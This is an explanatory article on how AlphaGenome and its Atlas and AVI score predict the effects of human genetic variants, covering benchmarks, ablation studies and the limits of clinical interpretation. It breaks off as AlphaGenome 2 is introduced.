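AlphaGenome's predictions can vary widely even among variants with good statistical evidence for a role in disease. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* scored five fine-mapped variants for this inflammatory disease of the spine. The results were mixed, but one variant, rs79032618, was in the top 1% for six kinds of score, including accessibility and expression.

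### The direction of an effect

Researchers use a genome-wide association study (GWAS) to find variants that are more common in people with a disease or with a higher value of some trait. The study usually identifies a region of the genome but does not show which gene is involved or whether more or less of that gene's product raises the risk. Drug developers need to know the direction of this effect to decide whether a drug should block the product or boost it.

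Avsec and colleagues tested how often, in 18,537 credible sets from such studies, AlphaGenome could predict whether a variant raises or lowers the expression of a plausible target gene. They used a score threshold at which 80% of the predicted directions for eQTLs had been correct.

| Rule | Credible sets with a predicted direction | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| At least one variant passes the threshold | 49% | 9,100 |
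| Scores weighted by each variant's probability of being causal | 11% | 2,000 |

The rules differ most when the variant with the strongest score is unlikely to be the cause. Suppose a set has three variants with expression scores of +0.02, −0.30 and +0.01, and their probabilities of being the cause are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the threshold is 0.2, the second variant passes, so the prediction under the looser rule is lower expression, despite that variant's 5% probability. The stricter rule gives no direction because the weighted sum, 0.018 − 0.015 + 0.0005 = 0.0035, is below the threshold. The stricter rule's 11% is therefore the more useful figure for anyone who wants to act on a prediction.

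Both percentages measure how often the model gives an answer, not how often the answer is right. The 80% accuracy was measured on eQTLs with a known target gene and a probable causal variant. In a GWAS region, researchers may have the wrong variant or the wrong gene, so the accuracy could well be lower. Even at 80%, about 400 of the 2,000 stricter predictions would have the wrong direction.

Researchers usually find a direction through colocalisation. They look for an eQTL in the same region and calculate the probability that a single variant causes both the expression difference and the trait. Avsec and colleagues required a probability above 0.95. AlphaGenome and colocalisation gave directions for largely different credible sets, so using both covers more of the genome, but one can rarely be used to check the other. Among the fifth of credible sets with the rarest variants, AlphaGenome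 gave a direction about four times as often as colocalisation. Colocalisation needs enough carriers to detect an eQTL, whereas AlphaGenome can score a variant regardless of how many people carry it.

### AlphaGenome Atlas and the AVI score

The analyses above start from a list of suspected variants, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), released on 8 September, gives predictions for all of the roughly 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. The dataset takes up one petabyte (a million gigabytes) and also contains more than 2,500 recurring DNA motifs and their locations.

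Cheng, Taylor, Nicolaisen and colleagues (2026) describe the methods in a technical paper, also called *AlphaGenome Atlas*. According to a review of the paper by Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics group, the Atlas also covers more than 100 million insertions and deletions found in people. It holds about 27,000 numbers for the average variant. That is too many to read for each candidate, so the developers added a summary, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score.

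AVI is a separate model with 18 inputs:

- Ten summarise AlphaGenome's predictions, one for each kind of assay or process, such as ATAC-seq, RNA-seq and splicing.
- Four concern proteins. One is the score from AlphaMissense, and the others record whether the variant creates a stop signal or shifts the reading of the gene, removes the start signal, or removes the stop signal.
- Two measure conservation, the degree to which a letter has stayed the same across species.
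- Two record whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion.

For a single-letter variant, the raw score is, apart from constant terms,

Σ (wᵢ + uᵢ) xᵢ,

where the x values are the first 16 inputs. The weights w are the same for every variant. A small neural network calculates the weights u from the variant's own inputs, so a strong splicing prediction can count for more in one variant than in another. The released score averages six such models.

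The final AVI score is a rank. If f is the share of possible single-letter variants with a raw score at least as high, then

AVI = −10 log₁₀ f.

A score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10% of possible variants, 20 in the top 1% and 30 in the top 0.1%. The top 1% still contains about 90 million variants. A score of 20 doesn't mean a 99% chance of causing disease.

The developers trained AVI on gnomAD, a public database of human variation, rather than on diagnoses. They treated variants with a frequency below 0.1% as probably harmful and more common ones as probably neutral. Harmful variants tend to stay rare because their carriers have fewer surviving children. They also balanced the two groups by the type of letter change and the letters on either side, since some sequences mutate more often than others.

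Frequency is a rough substitute for harm. Most rare variants are probably rare because they arose recently, so the "harmful" group contains many harmless ones. A variant that causes illness only in old age may hardly affect how many children people have, so selection does little to make it rare. But frequency data cover far more variants than clinical databases, and they make the model less dependent on earlier clinical judgements.

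Each score comes with attributions that show how much each input contributed. For example, a hypothetical variant's raw score might exceed the average by 2.5, with 1.8 from splicing, 0.6 from conservation and 0.1 from everything else. A researcher would then look at the splicing predictions. If conservation had contributed most, the attributions would suggest that the DNA letter matters, but not how. The attributions explain how AVI reached its score, but experiments are needed to test whether the cell behaves the same way.

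### *DNM1*: from a prediction to a laboratory check

In the Atlas announcement, Google DeepMind describes a case from GREGoR, a consortium that studies unsolved rare diseases. Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and colleagues at the Broad Institute used AVI to rank variants that earlier analyses had passed over. The ranking led them to a variant in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy that impairs brain development. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which would make the protein abnormally long.

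The team then tested this kind of effect in the laboratory. According to Switzerland Omics, they changed 265 letters of the gene and measured the use of the alternative splice site for 796 variants in five cell lines. Each letter can change in three ways, giving 795 possible single-letter variants, so the screen covered essentially all of them. The results confirmed the predicted splicing error and revealed nearby variants with similar effects.

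| Score | auPRC in the *DNM1* screen |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome, combined splicing score | 0.943 |
| AVI, splicing attribution | 0.943 |
| SpliceAI | 0.940 |
| Pangolin | 0.939 |

This is good evidence that the model identified the right mechanism. But SpliceAI and Pangolin did nearly as well, so AlphaGenome wasn't the only model that could predict the error. The Atlas may have helped more by listing splicing, expression and protein effects together, so the researchers didn't have to guess the mechanism before choosing a tool. The announcement describes one success but doesn't give the number of unsolved cases in which the team tried the same approach.

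### Rare variants in the UK Biobank

Researchers may find a rare variant by studying a single family, but too few people in a population carry it for an ordinary association test to reliably detect its effect. Geneticists therefore group rare variants and test them together. A burden test, for example, compares people who carry any variant in the group with people who carry none. It works poorly if most variants in the group have no effect on the trait.

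Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas to choose better groups of variants. Hawkes looked for rare non-coding variants associated with the blood levels of 2,028 proteins, using data from up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants. The statistical tests were established, but keeping only variants in the top 1% of AlphaGenome or AVI scores was new. The clearest example is the DNA upstream of *PLA2G7*, which encodes a blood protein linked to ageing.

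| Variants included | Number | Best test | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare variants | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Filtered with JARVIS, an older score | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Top 1% by AVI | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ |

The unfiltered result did not pass the study's threshold, which was very strict because of the number of tests. ACAT-O combines several tests and works better than a burden test when only a few variants matter. After the AVI filter, the plain burden test was enough. It associated the four variants with a protein level 1.73 standard deviations lower.

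Filtering helps because variants with no effect dilute the average difference. If each of the 526 variants had equally many carriers and only these four had an effect, the average difference among all carriers would be 1.73 × 4 / 526, or about 0.01 standard deviations, which a burden test would have little chance of detecting.

Across all the proteins, filtering with the Atlas increased the number of independent rare non-coding associations by 22%. After Hawkes and colleagues also accounted for single variants already known to affect protein levels, 241 grouped associations remained, and 177 (73%) came from groups built with the Atlas. In a separate analysis of body mass index, filtering for the top 1% of non-coding variants led to 19 regions of the genome. Both Google DeepMind and the University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* describe these regions as guides for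 further research.

These results show that variants selected by the scores are more likely to be linked to human disease or traits. They don't show that any one variant acts through the predicted mechanism, as Switzerland Omics points out, because association tests don't measure mechanisms. When variants are filtered by AVI, the result can't be attributed entirely to AlphaGenome, since conservation may explain part of it.

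### When a benchmark mixes different parts of the genome

The most common test for a score like AVI is whether it separates pathogenic from benign variants in ClinVar. Lu and colleagues found that mixing genomic contexts can make a model look better on such a test than it is.

A score based only on a variant's class would reach an auROC of 0.74 on two of the splicing classes combined, but it would do no better than chance within either class. It would rate ten deep intronic variants from one patient equally, so it would not help a doctor choose among them.

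AVI invites this problem because its inputs include protein changes, so it can easily tell the contexts apart. Its developers avoided the worst of it by reporting ClinVar results separately for each class. Agentpedia's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), an unofficial guide to the technical paper, lists these auPRCs:

| Class of single-letter variant | AVI | Next best or better model |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star) |
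| Intronic | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star) |
| Synonymous | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD) |
| 3′ untranslated region | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star) |
| 5′ untranslated region | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star) |

The untranslated regions are the parts of the finished RNA before and after the protein-coding sequence. AVI's large leads for intronic, synonymous and 3′ variants remain when the classes are separated, so mixing those classes can't explain them. But its lead over GPN-Star on introns is little evidence that AVI improves on the specialised splicing models, because GPN-Star measures evolutionary constraint and did far worse than SpliceAI and Pangolin on the deep intronic variants from patients with retinal disease.

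As in the splicing tests, each class still mixes different kinds of variants, such as intronic variants next to a splice site and those in the middle of an intron. If the protein-altering class includes variants that create a stop signal, AVI also has a direct input for those.

Another problem with testing AVI on ClinVar is that AVI was trained on variant frequency, which laboratories use as evidence when they classify variants. A common variant is likely to receive a benign label, so some of AVI's success may come from predicting the evidence that the laboratories used.

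The other tests differ in how well they separate contexts:

- **The *TAL1* controls** do so best, because they lie at the same positions as the real mutations.
- **The *DNM1* screen** compares variants within a single 265-letter stretch, though some of those letters are closer to a splice site than others.
- **The trait variants** have matched controls, which removes the differences that the matching covers. The main results separate Mendelian from complex traits but combine variants from different kinds of non-coding DNA.

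Experiments that edit a gene in its natural place can test predictions without relying on ClinVar's labels. AVI's developers kept ten such screens out of training, and in eight of them AVI's scores had the highest correlation with the measured effects. Switzerland Omics would like a larger test in which researchers first choose variants of unknown significance, record the predicted size and direction of each effect, and then measure the effects.

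### Why a molecular effect is not a diagnosis

Even a perfect prediction of a variant's molecular effect would not establish that the variant causes a patient's disease. The affected gene has to matter in the tissue where the change occurs, and the change has to be large enough to affect health. For a recessive disease, both copies of the gene must be faulty, so a person with only one damaging variant is healthy but can pass it on. The gene must also explain the patient's symptoms.

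The *APOL4* variant rs9610445 lowers expression by a predicted 78%, yet GTEx includes donors with two copies of it. The project did not select its donors for a genetic disease, and these donors evidently reached adulthood despite the variant's large molecular effect.

AlphaGenome may also predict no effect on expression for a variant that does have one, according to Scientific American, so a low score can't rule a variant out. Žiga Avsec, who leads genomics at Google DeepMind, told the magazine that predicting how a disease appears from the genome is "an extremely hard problem" that the model doesn't solve.

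Clinical geneticists therefore combine predictions with other evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics*, a 2026 review, recommends using predictions for non-coding variants to decide which ones to investigate further. Useful evidence includes whether relatives with the disease share the variant, whether unrelated patients with similar symptoms have it, and whether the patient's RNA shows the expected change. In the *DNM1* case, the other evidence included the gene's known link to the disease and the laboratory screen. In *AlphaGenome Atlas*, Kohli and Avsec (2026) call the model's contribution "crucial supporting evidence".

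Predictions could eventually carry more weight as formal evidence. For variants that change a protein's amino acids, the expert group ClinGen already accepts some ranges of computer scores as moderate or strong evidence. It set those ranges by pooling variants from all genes. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) found that pooling hides large differences in how well the scores work in different genes. AVI could have the same problem because its scale ranks variants across the whole genome, so a score of 20 might be strong evidence in one gene and weak evidence in another. Google DeepMind has not validated AlphaGenome for clinical use.

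## What predicting the readouts together adds

The *TAL1* analysis and the AVI score both use many readouts from a single model. Such a model could have three advantages, and AlphaGenome could have any one of them without the others. Training on many readouts might make each prediction more accurate, comparing the outputs for one variant might reveal how the variant acts, and one model is more convenient than many.

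Predicting the readouts together is convenient because one run scores a variant on every readout, with the same input and often for the same cell type. It also let Google DeepMind build the Atlas by running one model on 9 billion variants instead of a different model for each readout. Both benefits would remain even if joint training had not improved any predictions.

### Testing whether joint training helps

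Comparing AlphaGenome with other models doesn't show whether joint training improves accuracy. Borzoi and Enformer also train on several readouts, so a lead over them could easily come from something else. ChromBPNet and Pangolin are specialized models, but they also differ from AlphaGenome in input length, architecture and training data.

Ablations are a better test because they change one ingredient and keep the rest. Avsec and colleagues trained models in which only one group of readouts could shape the shared part of the network:

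| Group | Output types | Human tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | DNase-seq, ATAC-seq and contact maps | 500 |
| Expression | RNA-seq, CAGE and PRO-cap | 1,225 |
| Splicing | Splice sites, splice site usage and splice junctions | 1,472 |
| Histone modifications | ChIP-seq for histone marks | 1,116 |

None of these groups includes transcription factor binding, which has 1,617 tracks. The researchers trained eight models per group from different random starts and compared them with four full models.

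The ablated models kept all their output heads, and each head still learned from its own data, but training the heads outside the chosen group did not change the encoder, transformers or decoder. In an accessibility-only model, for example, the RNA-seq head made its predictions from a description of the DNA shaped only by accessibility and contact data.

Comparing the accessibility-only model with the full model on accessibility shows whether training on the other readouts improves those predictions. The accessibility-only model's results on RNA-seq show how much a network can learn about expression from accessibility data alone. Poor results on readouts a model wasn't trained on are unsurprising. For example, training only on histone marks, which have a resolution of 128 bp, does little to make a network retain the exact position of a splice site.

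The full model generally did better than the single-group models, but the benefit depended on the task. Avsec and colleagues found that accessibility data alone worked well for predicting variants that affect accessibility, while the full set of readouts improved eQTL predictions. This makes biological sense, because an eQTL can act through more kinds of steps than a caQTL.

They also trained on all but one group at a time, and performance usually fell only modestly. When they instead added groups one after another, predictions for each kind of track improved most when they added that kind of data. Performance on the variant tests improved most with the initial addition of expression and accessibility data, and later additions helped less.

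### Why removing one group costs little

Avsec and colleagues suggest that the readouts are partly redundant. When a transcription factor activates an enhancer, the chromatin there opens, nearby histones gain marks such as H3K27ac, and a gene may produce more RNA. Several assays measure effects of the same event, so a model trained without one of them can still learn the factor's motif from the others.

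Measurements from people show a similar overlap. *Modeling cis-regulatory variation in human brain enhancers* examined 53,841 variants that affect chromatin accessibility and found that 9,469 of them (18%) also affected DNA methylation, a readout that AlphaGenome doesn't predict. For 96% of these shared variants, the two effects went in opposite directions, with more accessible DNA carrying less methylation, and the correlation between the effects was −0.78. Most of the accessibility variants had no detected effect on methylation, so the two readouts are not interchangeable. However, the methylation data came from bulk tissue, which can hide an effect that occurs in only one cell type.

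A group of readouts can contribute a lot even if removing it alone barely lowers a model's score. Suppose a model scores 0.80 with both accessibility and histone data, 0.79 with either one removed, and 0.70 with both removed. Removing one group lowers the score by only 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.10. Similarly, when researchers add groups one at a time, the order affects how much each appears to contribute, because a later group can add only what the earlier ones have not already supplied.

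Redundant measurements can also help a model separate biology from assay bias. The enzymes DNase I and Tn5 favour different DNA sequences. A sequence pattern that predicts a signal with only one enzyme may reflect that enzyme's bias, while a pattern that predicts a signal with both is more likely to reflect open chromatin. AlphaGenome learns from only the human and mouse reference genomes, so additional measurements of the same DNA could be especially useful.

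The ablations don't show whether the variety of the data matters or just the amount. The accessibility group has 500 human tracks, less than a tenth of the full model's 5,930. A fairer test would train every model on the same number of tracks, some models on one kind of readout and others on several.

Some of the benefit of joint training comes from combining cell types, even with a single readout. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* compared one accessibility model trained jointly on 10 cell lineages against an ensemble of 10 models, each trained on one lineage. The joint model better predicted both the differences between lineages and the accessibility of unseen regions within a lineage. AlphaGenome's single-group models already share data across cell types, so any gain of the full model over them is in addition to that benefit.

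Joint training can also do harm. Nagai and colleagues warn that signals common to many cell types can dominate the training loss, since a model reduces its total error most by learning what nearly all tracks share. It may not learn the weaker signals that distinguish closely related cells as well. An average score over all tracks can hide this problem.

### Resolution, input length and distillation

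The other ablations show that several of AlphaGenome's strengths have little to do with combining readouts.

| Ingredient | Settings compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the training data | 1, 2, 8, 32 and 128 bp | 1 bp is best, mainly for splicing and ATAC-seq tracks |
| Input length | 8, 32, 131 and 512 kb, and 1 Mb | 1 Mb is best for both training and prediction |
| Number of teachers in distillation | 1, 4 and 64 | A student of 64 teachers can match or beat an average of four models |
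| Random mutations in distillation | With and without | Removing them hurts predictions of eQTL direction most |

**Resolution.** The researchers made coarser training data by adding up the counts in each bin. For splice sites, they marked a whole bin as a donor or acceptor if it contained one. Coarser data reduced accuracy on ATAC-seq and on PSI5 and PSI3, which measure how a splice site divides its RNA among possible partners. A 128 bp bin can't distinguish two donors four bases apart. Accuracy on histone marks and DNA contacts hardly changed, because AlphaGenome already predicts them in bins of 128 and 2,048 bp.

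Resolution also made little difference in the variant tests. Many variant scores add up the signal over hundreds of bases or a gene's exons, which discards much of the fine detail. Single-base resolution therefore probably explains little of AlphaGenome's lead over Borzoi on eQTLs, although it is useful for seeing the exact position of a predicted splice site.

Models trained on inputs of 32 kb or less did worse than those trained on longer ones, even when given 1 Mb inputs for prediction. The researchers gave the models with shorter inputs more sequences at each training step, so every model processed the same total length of DNA, and the difference in performance wasn't due to training on less of it. The model trained on 1 Mb inputs also became less accurate when given shorter ones, but it often matched models trained at those lengths.

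Contact maps most obviously need a long input, since 8 kb covers only four of their bins. Expression scores need one too when the variant is far from the gene, because a 32 kb input centred on the variant reaches only 16 kb in each direction and leaves out many genes the variant might affect. But the length ablation alone doesn't show that the model weighs distant enhancers correctly, because a longer input also contains more of each gene and the DNA around it.

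For this experiment, Avsec and colleagues pretrained 64 models on the same part of the genome. They then distilled all 64 into a single student model, which learned to reproduce its teachers' predictions. The student was competitive with the average of four pretrained models, and sometimes better, with only one model to run. Distillation from a single teacher also improved predictions of caQTLs, splicing outliers and the direction of eQTL effects. This is more surprising because that student had no measurements that its teacher lacked, so the improvement must come from how it was trained.

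One likely explanation is that the student was trained on randomly mutated sequences. Without the mutations, performance fell by 0.06 for eQTL direction, 0.015 for splicing outliers, and 0.01 each for identifying causal eQTLs and sQTLs.

The loss of 0.06 is larger than AlphaGenome's entire lead over Borzoi in predicting eQTL direction, which is 0.05 (an auROC of 0.80 versus 0.75). The ablated models are not the released model, so one can't simply subtract the figures, but the comparison suggests that much of the lead comes from mutated inputs. Joint training on more readouts probably doesn't explain all of it.

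### Combining scores from several readouts

A researcher can also combine the readouts after training by feeding AlphaGenome's variant scores into a second, simpler model. Avsec and colleagues did this in several tests, and the table shows two of them.

| Test | Scores used | Fitted to examples from the test's dataset? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal eQTLs (auROC) | RNA-seq in the matching tissue | No | 0.68 |
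| Causal eQTLs (auROC) | All readouts | Yes | 0.75 |
| CAGI5 reporter assay (r) | DNase-seq in the matching cell type | No | 0.57 |
| CAGI5 reporter assay (r) | DNase-seq in all cell types | Yes | 0.63 |
| CAGI5 reporter assay (r) | DNase-seq, RNA-seq and histone marks in all cell types | Yes | 0.65 |

For eQTLs, the second model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might split variants first by the size of their accessibility scores, then by the size of their expression scores. The forest used the absolute values of the scores, so it could predict whether a variant was causal but not whether it raised or lowered expression. The researchers trained it on some chromosomes and tested it on others.

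The rise from 0.68 to 0.75 reflects two changes, because the random forest used more readouts and also learned from labelled examples. To separate the two, Avsec and colleagues trained another forest on RNA-seq scores alone, and the forest with all the readouts did better. The extra readouts therefore contribute something, but 0.07 is best treated as an upper limit on their contribution. Borzoi's 0.71 on the same task is also based on scores for several readouts, so AlphaGenome's lead of 0.04 doesn't measure the value of combining them either.

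Other readouts should help here because AlphaGenome's expression scores shrink with distance from the gene much faster than its accessibility scores do. A causal variant in a distant enhancer may have an expression score close to zero but still have a clear effect on the chromatin around it. A model that uses both scores can find such a variant, whereas one that uses only the expression score will probably miss it.

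For CAGI5, the second model was a LASSO regression, a linear formula that gives many inputs a weight of zero. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each promoter or enhancer. Using DNase-seq from all cell types raised the average correlation by 0.06, and adding RNA-seq and histone marks raised it by another 0.02. So three quarters of the gain came before any new type of readout was added. Part of that 0.06 must come from fitting the regression to measured effects, since the original score of 0.57 involved no such fitting.

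Even the remaining difference of 0.02 is uncertain, because the averages of 0.63 and 0.65 may cover slightly different sets of DNA. The regression on DNase-seq alone failed for the *F9* promoter in one comparison, so the researchers left *F9* out of the averages for DNase-seq regressions. The evidence that several readouts are better than one is weak for short pieces of DNA on a plasmid.

### Telling mechanisms apart

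Two variants can lower a gene's RNA by the same amount through different mechanisms. With several outputs, a researcher can look for the pattern that each mechanism should produce. The table shows idealised patterns for variants that reduce working RNA.

| How the variant acts | Accessibility at the variant | Start of transcription | Splice junctions | RNA-seq coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens an enhancer or promoter | Falls | Falls | Proportions stay the same | Falls across the gene |
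| Breaks a splice site | Little change | Little change | One disappears and another may appear | Falls over an exon, or across the gene if the RNA is unstable |
| Makes the RNA end too early | Little change | Little change | Junctions beyond the new end disappear | Falls beyond the new end |
| Makes the finished RNA less stable | Little change | PRO-cap stays the same but CAGE falls | Proportions stay the same | Falls across the gene |

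Researchers should compare the proportions of junctions rather than their raw counts, because every junction count falls when a gene makes less RNA. The comparison in the last row works because CAGE counts depend on how long the RNA lasts and PRO-cap counts don't. But there are PRO-cap tracks for only six human samples, so this comparison is rarely possible.

A researcher who saw only the expression score for the *APOL4* variant rs9610445 might look for a damaged enhancer. Predicting splicing as well can reveal a broken splice donor, which calls for a different experiment and perhaps a different treatment. Switzerland Omics considers this kind of output more interesting than a score that only ranks variants by likely harm.

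Real variants can produce less tidy patterns. A change near the start of a gene might affect both a transcription factor's motif and a splice site, and a small effect might be visible in only one readout. A prediction of no change may also be wrong. There are no direct variant tests for histone marks, the start of transcription or DNA contacts, so patterns that depend on them deserve less confidence.

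Another difficulty is that if a cell type has RNA-seq but no accessibility data, the original AlphaGenome can't predict both for it. Researchers have to use a related cell type or an average over tissues, as Avsec and colleagues did for *TAL1*. According to Gayoso and colleagues, AlphaGenome 2 can fill in unmeasured tracks and so predict several readouts in the same cell type. The completed pattern is easier to compare, but nobody can yet check the parts of it that have never been measured in that cell type.

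Avsec and colleagues support the claim about mechanisms mainly with individual cases, such as *APOL4*, *DLG1* and *TAL1*. Each of their 26 variant tests measures success on one kind of effect. A direct test would count how often the pattern of outputs identified the right mechanism in a large set of variants with known mechanisms.

### Why agreement between outputs is weak evidence

Suppose AlphaGenome predicts that a variant closes an enhancer and lowers a gene's expression. Both predictions come from the same description of the DNA, so one mistake about a motif can change both. The accessibility prediction therefore isn't independent support for the expression prediction, as a separate experiment would be.

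Suppose two of AlphaGenome's predictions each have a 20% chance of being wrong. Both would be wrong in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2) if the errors were independent, but in 20% if the same mistake always caused both. AlphaGenome probably falls between these extremes, because its outputs share most of the network but use different final weights. Agreement between AlphaGenome and a separately trained model would usually be stronger evidence than agreement between AlphaGenome's own outputs, although separate models often learn from the same public data.

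A difference between outputs can be more informative than agreement. If a variant lowers predicted expression but leaves predicted accessibility unchanged, its predicted effect differs from that of a variant that closes an enhancer. This distinction could be wrong, but it shows that the outputs don't all simply repeat the same change.

The model also computes nearly all the tracks directly from the shared description, each through its own formula. It has no built-in order of events, and the accessibility prediction doesn't feed into the RNA prediction. The network can learn that open chromatin and RNA tend to occur together without representing one as causing the other. If a researcher set an enhancer's predicted accessibility to zero by hand, the predicted RNA would stay the same.

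Some models do use one readout to predict another. *Refining sequence-to-expression modelling with chromatin accessibility* describes a model that takes both DNA sequence and measured ATAC-seq data as input. It predicted expression better than models given only DNA or only ATAC-seq, and the improvement was larger for genes whose expression varies most. The ATAC-seq data also made the model depend less on how many CG pairs the DNA contained.

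That design is harder to use for studying variants because the measured ATAC-seq describes the original DNA. A researcher who changes a letter also has to measure or predict the new accessibility. Even this model learns an association between accessibility and expression, which doesn't by itself show that one causes the other.

### The protein behind a motif

Xiong, Liu and Wang (2026) show in *An atlas of transcription factor cooperation* that when in silico mutagenesis identifies a motif, it is often unsafe to assume that the protein the motif is named after binds there. They studied 1,552 cases in which one motif helped to predict how strongly another factor binds in a particular cell type. To infer the mechanism in each case, they used a system of AI agents that tested competing explanations against measured data.

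The system reached a conclusion in 1,146 cases:

- In 300, the information lay in the DNA sequence itself, often because the factor recognised the motif directly.
- In 363, another protein bound the motif and then recruited, stabilised or blocked the factor.
- In 483, the motif marked a kind of chromatin or genome organisation that affected binding.

The protein a motif was named after was the one that bound it in only 33% of these cases. A model could therefore predict binding accurately from the right motif while its user draws the wrong conclusion about which protein is involved.

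Xiong and colleagues then used AlphaGenome's joint outputs to test some of these conclusions. In one case, the system had inferred that the activator USF2 was binding to a motif whose name suggested TCFL5, which databases list as a repressor. When the researchers scrambled the motif, AlphaGenome predicted that USF2 binding would disappear and the CAGE signal would fall. Removing a repressor's binding site should normally raise transcription, so the two predictions together support USF2 over TCFL5.

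In 156 of 180 cases with an unexpected protein, scrambling the motif significantly reduced that protein's predicted binding. This supports the inferences, but it is not fully independent evidence, because AlphaGenome was trained on binding data from some of the same cell lines and could have learned the same associations that the agents used.

### Checking the steps by experiment

Despite these objections, a predicted mechanism is useful because it gives experimenters something specific to test. Researchers can test a low expression score only by checking whether RNA falls. If AlphaGenome also predicts a lost motif and closed chromatin, they can check each step and learn something different from each one that fails. After editing the variant in cells, they could compare the predictions with measurements that don't share AlphaGenome's errors, using ChIP-seq for binding, ATAC-seq for accessibility,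 and RNA-seq for expression and splicing.

Xiong and colleagues used existing laboratory data to check one inferred step. In K562 cells, the factor TEAD4 bound more strongly at sites with a motif named after GATA5, but these cells make very little GATA5. The system generated the hypothesis that the related proteins GATA1 and GATA2 were binding there and helping TEAD4. In cells with reduced GATA1, TEAD4 binding fell, especially at the sites where GATA1 had bound most strongly.

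At the same sites, CTCF binding showed no general loss and H3K27ac fell only slightly, so the enhancers had not simply shut down. This is good evidence that TEAD4 depends on GATA1 at these sites. It doesn't show that the motif is responsible, because reducing GATA1 affects the whole cell. Changing the motif at individual sites would test that.

Measuring only the final result of a DNA change leaves most of the mechanism unknown. For example, Liu and colleagues measured only RNA and protein after editing *RHD*, so they could not tell whether the stronger edit stopped a factor from binding, closed the chromatin or disturbed some later step.

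Even a full set of measurements after an edit might not show which change caused the others. Experimenters can investigate this by blocking an intermediate step. If a variant lowers expression by destroying a factor's binding site, it should have little effect in cells that lack the factor. If expression still falls by the same amount, the variant must act in some other way, even if AlphaGenome predicted every readout correctly. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) recommend feeding the results of such experiments back into training, so that models learn from changes to DNA as well as from the DNA that cells already have.

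## Differences between tissues, cell types and cell states

The same variant can lower a gene's expression in one cell type and have no effect in another, so an experimenter testing a predicted mechanism has to choose which cells to edit. Cells in one body carry nearly the same DNA but contain different transcription factors. GATA1, for example, is plentiful in developing red blood cells and almost absent from neurons. A variant that breaks a GATA1 motif could therefore weaken an enhancer in developing red blood cells and have no effect in neurons.

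These differences last because transcription factors also switch on the genes for other factors, and sometimes their own. Cells of the same type can also be in different cell states, which are shorter-lived. A T cell fighting an infection uses some genes that a resting T cell does not.

The original AlphaGenome takes the same stretch of DNA as input for liver and for brain, and it receives no list of the proteins in a cell. Any difference between the two predictions therefore has to come from parameters that the model learned separately for each track.

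### Why ranking genes is easier than comparing tissues

Some genes are thousands of times more active than others, while a typical gene's activity differs much less between two tissues. A model can therefore score well by learning what makes a gene active everywhere, such as a strong promoter, even if it fails to predict differences between tissues. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

| Gene | Measured in heart | Measured in liver | Predicted in heart | Predicted in liver |
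|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 140 | 150 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The model correctly ranks gene A above gene B in both tissues, and the correlation across all four values is 0.95 on a log scale. But it predicts that gene A is slightly more active in the liver, when gene A is actually twice as active in the heart. It predicts no difference between the tissues for gene B, which is four times as active in the liver as in the heart.

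Researchers can test this directly with the log fold change, which here is log₂(heart / liver). The measured values are +1 for gene A and −2 for gene B, and the predicted values are −0.1 for gene A and 0 for gene B.

### How well the original model predicts differences

Avsec and colleagues measured the accuracy of predicted gene expression on unseen DNA in three ways. They first calculated the correlation across all genes within each track, which mostly reflects how well the model ranks genes. For the other two measures, they adjusted the values so that every track had the same overall distribution, then looked at how specific a gene's expression is to a tissue or cell type. They compared genes within a track, to see which are unusually active in the liver, for instance, and compared the values for a single gene across tracks, to see where it is most active.

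AlphaGenome's developers conclude that it predicts overall expression well but that differences between cell types remain difficult to predict. It improves on Borzoi by 14.7% at predicting log fold changes in expression between cell types, but this is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how accurate the predictions are.

AlphaGenome predicts differences in DNA contacts between cell types less well than it predicts whole contact maps. Its correlation is 0.79 for whole maps and 0.42 for the differences between embryonic stem cells and skin fibroblasts, though the second figure is still 42.3% better than Orca's.

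Part of the drop from 0.79 to 0.42 probably comes from noise in the measurements. Subtracting one cell type's map from another's cancels out whatever the two share but leaves the noise from both. Suppose that each measured value is the sum of a shared part with variance 8, a part specific to the cell type with variance 1, and noise with variance 1. A perfect model would predict everything except the noise, so its correlation with the measurements would be √(9/10) = 0.95 within one cell type, but only √(2/4) = 0.71 for the difference between two. Judging the model fairly would therefore require knowing how well a repeat of the same experiment predicts these differences.

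### Limits of a fixed list of tracks

Most of the 5,930 human tracks on the original model's fixed list come from cell lines or from bulk samples, in which experimenters grind up a piece of tissue and measure all its cells together.

Bulk data can hide what happens in a rare cell type. Suppose 10% of the cells in a tissue are immune cells, all the cells express a gene equally, and a variant halves its expression in the immune cells only. The tissue's total expression of the gene falls to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 of its former level. Even a perfect prediction of this 5% drop would make an important variant look trivial, and it would not show that the change was in the immune cells.

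The model's design adds to the problem because thousands of tracks share one description of the DNA. Gayoso and colleagues explain that this sharing is efficient but spreads the model's capacity thinly, so it has trouble with small differences between related cell types. They also note that other groups had tried training on single-cell data or giving the model a cell type as an input, but neither change alone had clearly improved on models such as Borzoi and AlphaGenome.

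### How AlphaGenome 2 uses a condition

Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome 2 on 11 November 2026. It takes a 1 Mb DNA sequence, the species, and a condition (a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state), and predicts the readouts for that one condition.

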